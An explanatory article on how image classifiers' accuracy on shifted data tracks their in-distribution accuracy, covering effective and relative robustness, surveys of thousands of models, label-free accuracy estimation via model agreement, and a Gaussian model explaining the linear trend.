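# Accuracy on the line: how accuracy and training data diversity predict robustness to distribution shift

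## Distribution shift and how robustness is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Most research on it uses image classifiers, programs that learn from a large set of labelled photographs and then assign labels to new ones. Their accuracy usually falls when the new photographs come from another place, year or collector, and a model is more robust the less its accuracy falls. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups compared large numbers of these models. They found that a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data could be closely predicted from its accuracy on familiar data. Most techniques designed for robustness barely changed this relationship, but training on very large and varied collections of images did change it. These findings depend on a particular way of measuring robustness and on about a dozen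 test sets.

Classifying sea turtles and tortoises illustrates why accuracy falls under distribution shift. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, point out that people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land. In a collection of such photographs, both the background and the shape of the shell predict the label. A classifier that relies on the background scores well on held-out photographs from the same collection, where sea turtles also appear in water, but it may well label a sea turtle on a beach as a tortoise. The water is a spurious feature, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but elsewhere fails to predict it or predicts the wrong one.

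Nothing in standard training discourages this. Standard training (the literature also calls it empirical risk minimisation) looks for the model f with the lowest average error on the training data:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training favors any cue that lowers the average loss on these images, whether or not the cue would still work in photos taken on a beach.

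### The problem as stated in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe distributional change as one of five practical research problems related to accidents. They consider a model that learns from one distribution, p₀, and then has to work on another, p*, where its developers have little or no labelled data. They wanted a model that often performs well on p* and, where it does not, "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

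Their examples mostly concern the second demand. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones, yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. A cleaning robot that has found harsh chemicals useful on factory floors could do a lot of harm using them in an office. Such failures come without warning, and a safety check that depends on a trained model can fail in the same way.

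Accuracy measures only the first demand. A model can keep most of its accuracy under a shift and still give every wrong answer with full confidence, so good results on the measures below don't show that it meets the second. Amodei and colleagues mentioned training on several distributions at once as a possible remedy, in the hope that a model that works on all of them will also work on a new one. One of the researchers had already seen this happen in speech recognition.

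### Two accuracies, two kinds of shift

Every experiment of this type compares two numbers for each model. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers on test data from a different source. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) follow these definitions strictly in most of the experiments in *Accuracy on the Line*. They train many models on samples from one distribution, test each model on that distribution and on a second one, and plot the two accuracies against each other. The terms are looser when a model was trained on some other dataset. "In-distribution" then means the source that the experimenters chose as their reference, usually ImageNet, and this choice affects the result.

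A natural shift is a difference between sets of unmodified real data. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing test data, for example by adding noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial changes (tiny alterations computed to make a model fail). The distinction is important in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020). Synthetic shifts are popular because researchers can define them exactly and apply them to any image. In a natural shift, the lighting, objects, composition and much else may change together in ways that nobody can specify precisely.

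### The test sets

ImageNet is the usual reference dataset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition, running since 2010, that made it the standard benchmark for recognising objects. The training set holds about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

ImageNetV2 is a new test set for ImageNet, built to match the original. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected images from a similar period on Flickr, the source of much of the original, had paid online workers check the labels as before, and kept 10,000 photographs. Accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. They attribute the drop to slightly harder images, because they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest candidates.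 How much of the drop is real remains in dispute. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that correcting for a statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was assembled would reduce the drop to 3.6%. Humans do about equally well on both sets, as Taori and colleagues note, so the labels don't explain the drop.

Four other test sets depart further from ImageNet:

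- ObjectNet contains crowd-sourced photographs of objects against varied backgrounds, at odd rotations and from odd viewpoints; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang and colleagues introduced, has black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries, tattoos and other renditions of 200 classes. ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to leave such pictures out.
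- ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that one particular classifier, a ResNet-50, got wrong. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), its creators downloaded 81,413 dragonfly pictures, for instance, and had 8,925 left after the filter. The finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

CIFAR-10 is a much smaller benchmark, with 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes (*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection*, 2016). Training on it takes little compute, so researchers can train and test thousands of models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) made the first new test set for it in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, and a version with 2,000 images is now called CIFAR-10.1. CIFAR-10.2 is a later reproduction. CINIC-10 keeps the ten labels but takes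 its images from ImageNet, and CIFAR-10-C applies 19 synthetic alterations to the original test images.

The last group comes from actual uses of image classifiers. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with the help of specialists in each field, and three of them recur in this literature. In iWildCam, classifiers identify which of 182 animal species appears in photographs from motion-triggered cameras that were absent from training. The angle, lighting and vegetation differ between cameras. In FMoW, classifiers trained on satellite images from before 2013 identify the type of building or land use in images from 2016 onwards, and the score is the accuracy for the worst-scoring region of the world. In one illustration, accuracy is 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. In Camelyon17, classifiers determine whether a patch of lymph node tissue contains tumour,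 using slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. Hospitals stain their slides differently. All three datasets remain in use, for example in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025).

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues picked datasets on which standard training did substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution, and excluded candidates whose shifts caused no appreciable drop. WILDS therefore includes examples of harmful shifts but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

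### Why raw OOD accuracy misleads

OOD accuracy, the obvious measure for ranking models by robustness, also reflects how accurate they are on the standard test. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second has 90% and 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy by one point, but only because it was the better classifier to begin with. Its accuracy fell 14 points under the shift and the first model's fell only 5, so it seems odd to call the second more robust.

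Ranking models by the size of the drop is also imperfect, because the more accurate models that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNetV2 lost less accuracy. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 12.5 percentage points, from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model of 2018 fell 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%. A smaller drop may therefore reflect only ordinary progress in accuracy. Comparing robustness requires an estimate of the OOD accuracy that a model with a given ID accuracy would normally have.

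### Logit and probit scales

Such an estimate comes from fitting a straight line through many models' pairs of accuracies, and on plain percentages a straight line eventually gives absurd answers. Recht and colleagues fitted one for CIFAR-10:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

For a model with 40% accuracy on the original test, the formula predicts about -5% on the new one. Accuracy must be between 0 and 100%, so no sloping line can hold indefinitely.

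The remedy is to stretch the scale near its ends with a logit or probit transform. The logit of an accuracy p is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)). Accuracies of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to odds of 1 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, so their logits (0, 1.10 and 2.20) are evenly spaced. A one-point gain in accuracy covers more distance on this scale near 100% than near 50%, which fits the common view that the last points are the hardest to gain. The probit of p is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It is the value below which a share p of the area under the normal curve lies. The probits of the same three accuracies are 0, 0.67 and 1.28.

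Taori and colleagues transform accuracies with the logit, and Miller and colleagues use the probit. Both functions map the interval from 0 to 1 onto the entire real line, and their curves have nearly the same shape. The choice is justified empirically as well as mathematically, since both groups report that the models fall closer to a straight line after the transformation.

### Effective and relative robustness

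With a line in hand, Taori and colleagues define the baseline function β(x) as the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. They fit it on the logit scale:

logit β(x) = a · logit(x) + b

The slope a and the offset b come only from standard models, which have no special robustness technique and no training data beyond the usual ImageNet set. Effective robustness is then

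ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. In a plot with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis, ρ is a model's height above the line, converted back into percentage points. An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero.

ImageNetV2 provides a worked example. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, report that most ImageNet models lose 12 points there, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP is OpenAI's 2021 model, which learned from 400 million images and their captions, and later controlled experiments trace its advantage to that data. Take two models that both score 75% on ImageNet:

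- The typical model scores 75 − 12 = 63% on ImageNetV2, so β(75%) is 63%. (The plain-scale line of Recht and colleagues, 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, gives the same figure.)
- The CLIP model scores 75 − 6 = 69%.
- Its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points.

The difference between the two drops equals ρ here only because both models start from 75%. For models with different ID accuracies one has to go back to the line. If the hypothetical pair of models from earlier had earned their scores on ImageNetV2, the plain-scale line would predict 68.6% for the first and 79.7% for the second. The first would then have an effective robustness of about +6 points and the second about −4, which reverses the order that raw OOD accuracy gave. (The second figure is rough, since no model behind that line exceeded 83%.)

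Effective robustness is only as reliable as the fitted line it is measured against. ObjectNet and ImageNet-R cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so acc₁ has to come from ImageNet images of those same classes, or the two accuracies would describe different tasks. On ImageNet-A, the filtering bends the trend at the ResNet-50's own accuracy, and Taori and colleagues fit a separate line on each side of that point. A test set of 10,000 images determines a model's accuracy only to within about 1 point either way, so an effective robustness of half a point is within sampling error.

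Effective robustness has another weakness, which is that a technique can raise it by making a model worse. The second measure, relative robustness, guards against this. For a model f′ that results from applying a technique to a model f,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

This is the change in OOD accuracy, regardless of any change in ID accuracy. The figures below are invented and use the plain-scale ImageNetV2 line as the baseline.

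| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy predicted by the line | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75% | 63% | 63% | 0 | – |
| With technique A | 80% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 | +5.6 |
| With technique B | 60% | 50% | 46.4% | +3.6 | −13 |
| With technique C | 76% | 68% | 64.2% | +3.8 | +5 |

Technique A makes the classifier more accurate, and its gain under shift is exactly what any equally accurate model would show. Reporting τ alone would credit it with robustness it does not confer. Technique B lifts the model above the line but lowers its accuracy on the shifted data by 13 points, so no user would want it. Only technique C both lifts the model above the line and improves its accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a useful technique score above zero on both measures. However, measuring relative robustness requires a version of the same model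 without the technique. A model like CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in its data, labels and training objective all at once, so it has no obvious counterpart. For such models, researchers usually report effective robustness alone.

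## Surveys of many models: OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy

The straight line behind effective robustness came from an experiment on overfitting to test sets. By 2018, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. They routinely picked models for their test scores, so those scores were no longer a fair estimate of accuracy on new images. Some of the progress on these benchmarks might therefore have been overfitting, in which models come to suit particular test images without getting better at recognising objects. Recht and colleagues built new test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, to check.

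### Rebuilding two test sets

CIFAR-10 came first, partly because its origins are well documented. Its images belong to a larger collection called Tiny Images, which has much finer labels, so Recht and colleagues could match the mix of subjects within each class as well as the classes themselves. Even so, a drop in accuracy between an old test set S and a new one S′ has three possible components:

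acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

Here D is the distribution behind the old test set and D′ the distribution behind the new one.

- acc(S) − acc(D) is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which years of tuning have inflated the old score.
- acc(D) − acc(D′) is the distribution gap, a real difference between the two sources.
- acc(D′) − acc(S′) is sampling error, which is far too small to explain a drop of 11 points.

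Comparing the accuracy drops of models from a whole decade makes it possible to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, which can't be done with one model. Later models had been tuned for more rounds on the same test images. If overfitting explained their high scores, accuracy would have kept rising on the old images but levelled off on the new ones, and a plot of accuracy on the new images against accuracy on the old would flatten towards the right.

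Recht and colleagues found that accuracy gains on the old test images carried over in full to the new ones. The fitted lines have slopes above 1 (1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet). On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points, and the newest models had the smallest drops. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before the era of deep networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of models hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both ImageNet test sets, and ResNet-152 came 21st on both. The model that came first on the old ImageNet images came third on the new ones, and the one that came fourth came first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, so this change means little.

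This is strong evidence against the kind of overfitting that people feared most, in which recent progress is an illusion. A milder kind is still possible, in which tuning might have inflated every model's old score by roughly the same amount. The new scores would then all be lower than the old ones, but the ranking and the slope wouldn't change. Testing for that would require new images from exactly the old distribution, which Recht and colleagues didn't have.

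They did show that a distribution gap this large is easy to produce. They assembled three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, which differed in how often online workers had selected each image as an example of its class. Compared with the original test set, classifiers' average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the images that workers selected most often, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers selected, and 11.8 points lower on the set that became the standard ImageNetV2, whose selection rates match the original's most closely. The choice of images moved average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the difference between the weakest and the strongest convolutional networks (then the dominant type of image classifier) developed after AlexNet. The models still fell close to a straight line on all three sets.

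### More than 3,000 models

Results from rebuilt copies of two benchmarks, and mostly from one family of networks, are a narrow basis for a general claim. To learn how far the pattern extends, Miller and colleagues trained models of many types for each pair of distributions, varying the amount of data, the optimisation method and the random starting point. For each pair, they then fitted a line to the models' ID and OOD accuracies on probit scales.

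The experiments involved over 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. The table gives R² for each fit. R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 would mean that every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
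| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (a similar benchmark from another source) | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | FMoW, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects whose pose the model estimates) | Same objects, other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
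| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | iWildCam, new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, from scratch | iWildCam, new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The FMoW result is probably the most persuasive, because the shift arose in a real use of satellite images, it combines a change of years with a change of regions, and nobody built the test set to resemble the training data. iWildCam is much weaker evidence. For models trained from scratch, the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, although Miller and colleagues list iWildCam among the shifts with precise trends. Six of the eleven fits also concern CIFAR-10, whose images are so small that training a thousand models takes little compute. R² also rises with the spread in the models' accuracy. A collection that runs from very poor classifiers to excellent ones can have an R² near 1 even if the line is of little use for predicting which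 of two excellent ones will do better.

Some shifts produced no such line. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, models with the same ID accuracy had very different accuracy on the new hospital's slides. The same was true under some kinds of synthetic noise.

Where the line held, models stayed close to it even when their training changed. Miller and colleagues varied one factor at a time for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2. In one experiment, they changed the size of the network, the optimisation settings and the strength of regularisation (penalties that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely). In another, they tested networks after every pass through the training data. In a third, they trained on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of the usual images. Each change shifted ID accuracy, sometimes by a lot, and OOD accuracy shifted by the amount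 the line predicted, with an R² of 0.99 in all three experiments. The same pattern held on CINIC-10, the fog images, YCB-Objects and FMoW.

More training images from the same source therefore improve accuracy under shift, but only as much as any other way of reaching the same ID accuracy would. Relative robustness goes up, while effective robustness stays at about zero.

The cause of the line can't be specific to deep networks, because older types of classifier lay on it too. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training images and gives a new image the label of the most similar ones, without learning any features. Kernel machines, which also predate deep learning, compare images using a fixed similarity formula. Both are much less accurate than neural networks on CIFAR-10, and both lose about as much accuracy under shift as an equally inaccurate neural network would.

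### What older theory allows

Statisticians and computer scientists had studied the relation between the two accuracies long before these surveys. Their typical result is an upper bound on the difference for a model f:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here d is a distance between the two distributions, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same event. If this distance is 0.2, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy may have any OOD accuracy from 70% to 100%, and two classifiers with this ID accuracy may differ by almost 30 points out of distribution. The bound limits OOD accuracy to a narrow range only when d is close to zero, and the two accuracies are then almost equal.

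Such bounds don't describe what the surveys found. On ImageNetV2, accuracy falls by 11 points or more, yet a model's ID accuracy almost completely determines its OOD accuracy. This is consistent with the bounds, which must hold for the worst possible classifier, while the surveys cover classifiers that people actually train. It is still unclear why trained classifiers stay so close together within the wide range the theory permits. Miller and colleagues offer a theorem about normally distributed data as a first step toward an answer.

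### Question answering

The pattern also appears in question answering. SQuAD, a 2016 benchmark, pairs Wikipedia passages with questions whose answers appear word for word in the passage. Models are usually scored by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built new test sets by repeating the original procedure on four sources of text, then tested over 100 models from the public leaderboard. They found no sign of overfitting on fresh Wikipedia passages. Scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The relationship between original and new scores was close to linear, with R² between 0.89 and 0.99 even before any transformation.

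Unlike most image surveys, this experiment also tested humans. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each test set themselves, after practising on 500. They averaged 95.1 on the original data, the same as the best model, XLNet. On the Amazon reviews they scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. The human scores lie far above the line, so the new passages can't simply be harder for every reader. Equal ID scores don't guarantee equal OOD scores, although the models of 2020 with equal ID scores had nearly equal OOD scores.

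*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the survey to more than 350 models and 15 OOD datasets, including school exams, film plots and medical articles. The models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Among those fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, neither size nor architecture consistently affected effective robustness. Language models that answered without further training, either zero-shot or after seeing a few worked examples in their input, lay well above the line. The best model given worked examples did about as well out of distribution as the best fine-tuned model, although it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. Because these language models were not fine-tuned on SQuAD, it is only a reference dataset for them, and the comparison is looser than in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

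### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

A hospital that had already fitted the line could use it to predict a classifier's accuracy on its own scans. But fitting the line requires the OOD accuracies of several models, and therefore labelled OOD data, which is usually unavailable. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for OOD labels for neural networks by measuring how often two models give the same answer.

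For two models h and h′, agreement is the share of images on which h(x) = h′(x). Baek and colleagues plotted each pair's agreement on OOD images against its agreement on ID images. Where accuracy was on the line, so was agreement, and the two lines nearly coincided:

Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(h)) = a · Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h)) + b

Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD(h, h′)) = a · Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID(h, h′)) + b

The slope a and the intercept b are approximately the same in both equations. This is surprising, since two models can agree on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. It also does not follow from accuracy on the line alone. For random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods, agreement often formed a line too, but a different line from accuracy.

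Researchers run several networks on labelled ID data and unlabelled OOD data, compute the agreement of every pair on each dataset, and fit a line to get a and b. They then put each network's ID accuracy into the first equation to estimate its OOD accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A Wide ResNet that Recht and colleagues tested scored 95.9% on the original CIFAR-10 test set. The probit of 95.9% is 1.739, so its estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is Φ(0.857 × 1.739 − 0.205) = Φ(1.286), or 90.1%. Its measured accuracy was 89.7%.

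A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others. For any pair, combining the two equations gives

½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(h′))] = Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD(h, h′)) + a · {½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h′))] − Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID(h, h′))}

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without OOD labels. Three or more networks give enough of these equations to solve for each unknown accuracy. The average error of this version was 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, 2.1 on ImageNetV2 and 1.3 on FMoW.

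The agreement-based estimate did worse on CIFAR-10.2, with an average error of 3.9 points. The accuracy and agreement lines visibly differ there. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the accuracy line predicts about 83.6% OOD accuracy and the agreement line about 87.6%. Errors were about 5 points on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, but the pairs in those agreement plots are scattered (R² of 0.23 and 0.42), so a user can see that the estimate may be unreliable. A user couldn't see this on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line fits almost perfectly (R² of 0.996) even though its predictions are slightly off.

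Pretrained models posed a new difficulty because lightly fine-tuned copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) compared three ways of making the copies differ. Shuffling the training data or giving each copy a different tenth of it left the copies agreeing too often on OOD data. Starting each copy with a different random last layer worked much better. On questions about Reddit posts, the average error was 3.5% of the true score with random last layers, compared with 9.6% with shuffled data and 13.9% with different subsets. The method fails for pretrained models used zero-shot.

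In the same experiments, fine-tuned language models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, fell on the same line relating OOD accuracy to ID accuracy, even though developers had pretrained them on different text. Pretrained image models often fall on different lines. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the text collections resembled one another more than image collections do, but they did not test this.

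In a broader trial, *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models. They scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the correct order of OOD accuracy, 0 if its order is unrelated to the correct one, and −1 if the order is reversed. They called a method effective on a dataset if its correlation exceeded 0.7. The agreement method was effective on 20 of the 29, more than any other method, and one based on models' confidence was effective on 19. The agreement method's correlation was 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.973 on ObjectNet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because wherever accuracy is on the line, sorting the models by ID accuracy already puts them in nearly the right order.

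The agreement method failed on Camelyon17 and CheXpert, where its rank correlations were −0.64 and −0.53 and the models it rated highest tended to be the worst. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays, and Yu and colleagues tested the models on sick women, the group on which they expected the models to do worst. The method also did poorly on CelebA (0.16), where models had to recognise blond hair and were tested on blond men. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so the models had learned to use sex as a cue and confidently labelled blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues blame such spurious features for the failures on tests of this kind. Models that rely on the same misleading cue make the same mistakes, so they can agree without being accurate.

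Refinement cannot fully remove this weakness, because two hospitals could have identical scans but different correct diagnoses, and every label-free method would give them the same accuracy estimate. *ALSA* (2025) introduces an estimator whose error stayed below 10% on every dataset tested, but like every such method, it cannot guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions.

### From prediction to intervention

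A line fitted to many models is a good basis for predicting the OOD accuracy of another model trained in a similar way, but a poor one for predicting the effect of a different kind of training. Every model in the CIFAR-10 fits was trained on CIFAR-10. The models differed in network design, training time and number of training images, so the survey can show that changing these keeps models on the same line. But the images always came from the same source, so no analysis of these models could reveal the effect of changing it.

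Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, any model that comes from standard training on the original dataset has an OOD accuracy within 1 percentage point of the value given by the line. They also show that other models can easily break this rule, so ID accuracy doesn't logically determine OOD accuracy. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier on the line with 90% ID accuracy has 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. If it answers at random among the ten classes half of the time, its accuracies become 50% and 45.3%. The line predicts 41.5% for a model with 50% ID accuracy, so random guessing has produced an effective robustness of almost 4 points.

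A trend can also fail to hold beyond the range of the data used to fit it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examines a related ability, recognising that an image is unlike the training data. It reports that, among versions of one network, this ability improved with ID accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the ordinary version, and declined very slightly beyond it. A line fitted only to the weaker versions would have wrongly predicted further improvement among the stronger ones.

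A real departure from the line on one OOD test may not carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them repeatedly during training on seven OOD datasets. At each stage they subtracted the OOD score predicted from ID performance, leaving a remainder close to effective robustness, and compared these remainders across datasets. The remainders rose and fell together for some pairs of datasets and moved in opposite directions for others, and the same pair could behave differently in another model. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because several of the scores were close to chance. Still, a gain in effective robustness on a single test set is weak evidence of robustness in general.

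Changing the training data source can produce a different line. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet classifiers to CIFAR-10 images without training them on CIFAR-10, the results fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets.

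## Mathematical models of why the line appears

The simplest model of the line, which Recht and colleagues proposed along with their first CIFAR-10 test set, divides images into easy and hard ones. Suppose that every test set mixes the two, that a classifier's accuracy on hard images is a linear function of its accuracy on easy ones, and that the new test set has a larger share of hard images. Overall accuracy on each test set is then a linear function of accuracy on easy images, so the two overall accuracies are linearly related. For example, suppose every classifier's error rate is e on easy images and 3e on hard ones, where e varies between classifiers. Its overall error rate is then 0.8e + 0.2 × 3e = 1.4e on an original test set with 20% hard images, and 2e on a new one with 50%. The new error rate is about 1.43 times the old one for every classifier.

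This model reproduces a slope above 1 on plain percentages, but Recht and colleagues offered it only as an illustration. It assumes that accuracy on hard images depends on accuracy on easy ones in the same way for every classifier, which is most of what needs explaining. In later models, the line follows from assumptions about the data or about the mistakes classifiers share.

### The Gaussian model

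Miller and colleagues start from the data. They consider two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and represent each image as a list x of d numbers. In the training distribution D, images of class +1 scatter around a centre μ and images of class −1 around the opposite point, −μ. The scatter is normal (Gaussian), with the same standard deviation σ in every direction:

x | y ~ N(μ · y, σ²I)

The shifted distribution D′ has new centres and a new spread:

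μ′ = α · μ + β · Δ

σ′ = γ · σ

Here α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers. An α below 1 brings the classes closer together, and a γ above 1 spreads each class out. Δ is a random vector of length 1, and β determines how far the centres move in its direction.

A linear classifier has one weight for each of the d numbers. It computes the weighted sum θᵀx and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 otherwise. For an image of class +1, this sum follows a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The answer is correct when the sum is above zero, which happens with probability

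acc_D(θ) = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖))

By symmetry, the same holds for class −1. Applying the probit to both sides removes Φ:

Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)

The right-hand side is the normalised margin, the distance from a class centre to the classifier's decision boundary measured in units of the spread. Putting μ′ and σ′ in place of μ and σ gives the accuracy after the shift:

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) + (β/(γσ)) · (θᵀΔ/‖θ‖)

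The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. Only the second term can differ between two classifiers with the same ID accuracy, and it depends on θᵀΔ/‖θ‖, the cosine of the angle between the weights and Δ. Because Δ has length 1, its d squared coordinates sum to 1 and average 1/d. Δ is random and equally likely to point in any direction, so its squared component along θ also averages 1/d, and the component is typically around 1/√d, or 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions.

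The theorem makes this precise. If θ does not depend on Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ))| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d)

Miller and colleagues simulated a case with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. If σ is 1, the bound for δ = 0.05 is 0.0043 on the probit scale, which is about 0.1 percentage points for a classifier with 81.5% OOD accuracy. A bound that holds for 1,000 classifiers at once is only 0.0073, because it depends on their number only through a logarithm. In the simulation, linear classifiers trained in different ways all fell on the predicted line, as did nearest neighbours, which the theorem doesn't cover.

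With a slope of 0.7, the model gives these accuracies:

| ID accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | OOD accuracy | Gap in points | OOD errors per ID error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.897 | 81.5% | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.151 | 87.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1.628 | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 99.9% | 3.090 | 2.163 | 98.5% | 1.4 | 15 |

The gap narrows as classifiers improve, but it closes only near 100% accuracy. However, the last column shows that a better classifier's ID error rate understates its error rate after the shift by a larger factor. A classifier with 99% ID accuracy makes five times as many errors after the shift.

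### Three ways to break the line

The theorem holds only if Δ is independent of the weights. An adversary who knows θ can choose Δ to point in the opposite direction. The cosine between them is then −1 rather than about 1/√d. In 100,000 dimensions, this makes the second term roughly 300 times its typical size. Other classifiers with the same ID accuracy but different weights may lose much less accuracy under the same shift. Miller and colleagues compare this with adversarial examples, where models of similar ID accuracy can differ widely in robustness depending on how they were trained.

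Pretraining can instead move a classifier above the line. After the shift, Δ is a cue that helps separate the classes, though it was almost useless in the training data. Training on D alone does not systematically lead a classifier to weight this cue correctly, but pretraining on data that contain it might. Suppose that β/(γσ) is 0.5 and that pretraining has raised the cosine between the weights and Δ to 0.5. The probit of OOD accuracy then rises by 0.25, so a classifier with 90% ID accuracy scores 87.4% out of distribution instead of 81.5%, an effective robustness of about 6 points.

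On this account, extra data help only if they carry information about the particular shift. Miller and colleagues' results with ImageNet pretraining fit this loosely. After fine-tuning, pretrained models stayed on the usual line on CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW but formed a different one on iWildCam. Miller and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

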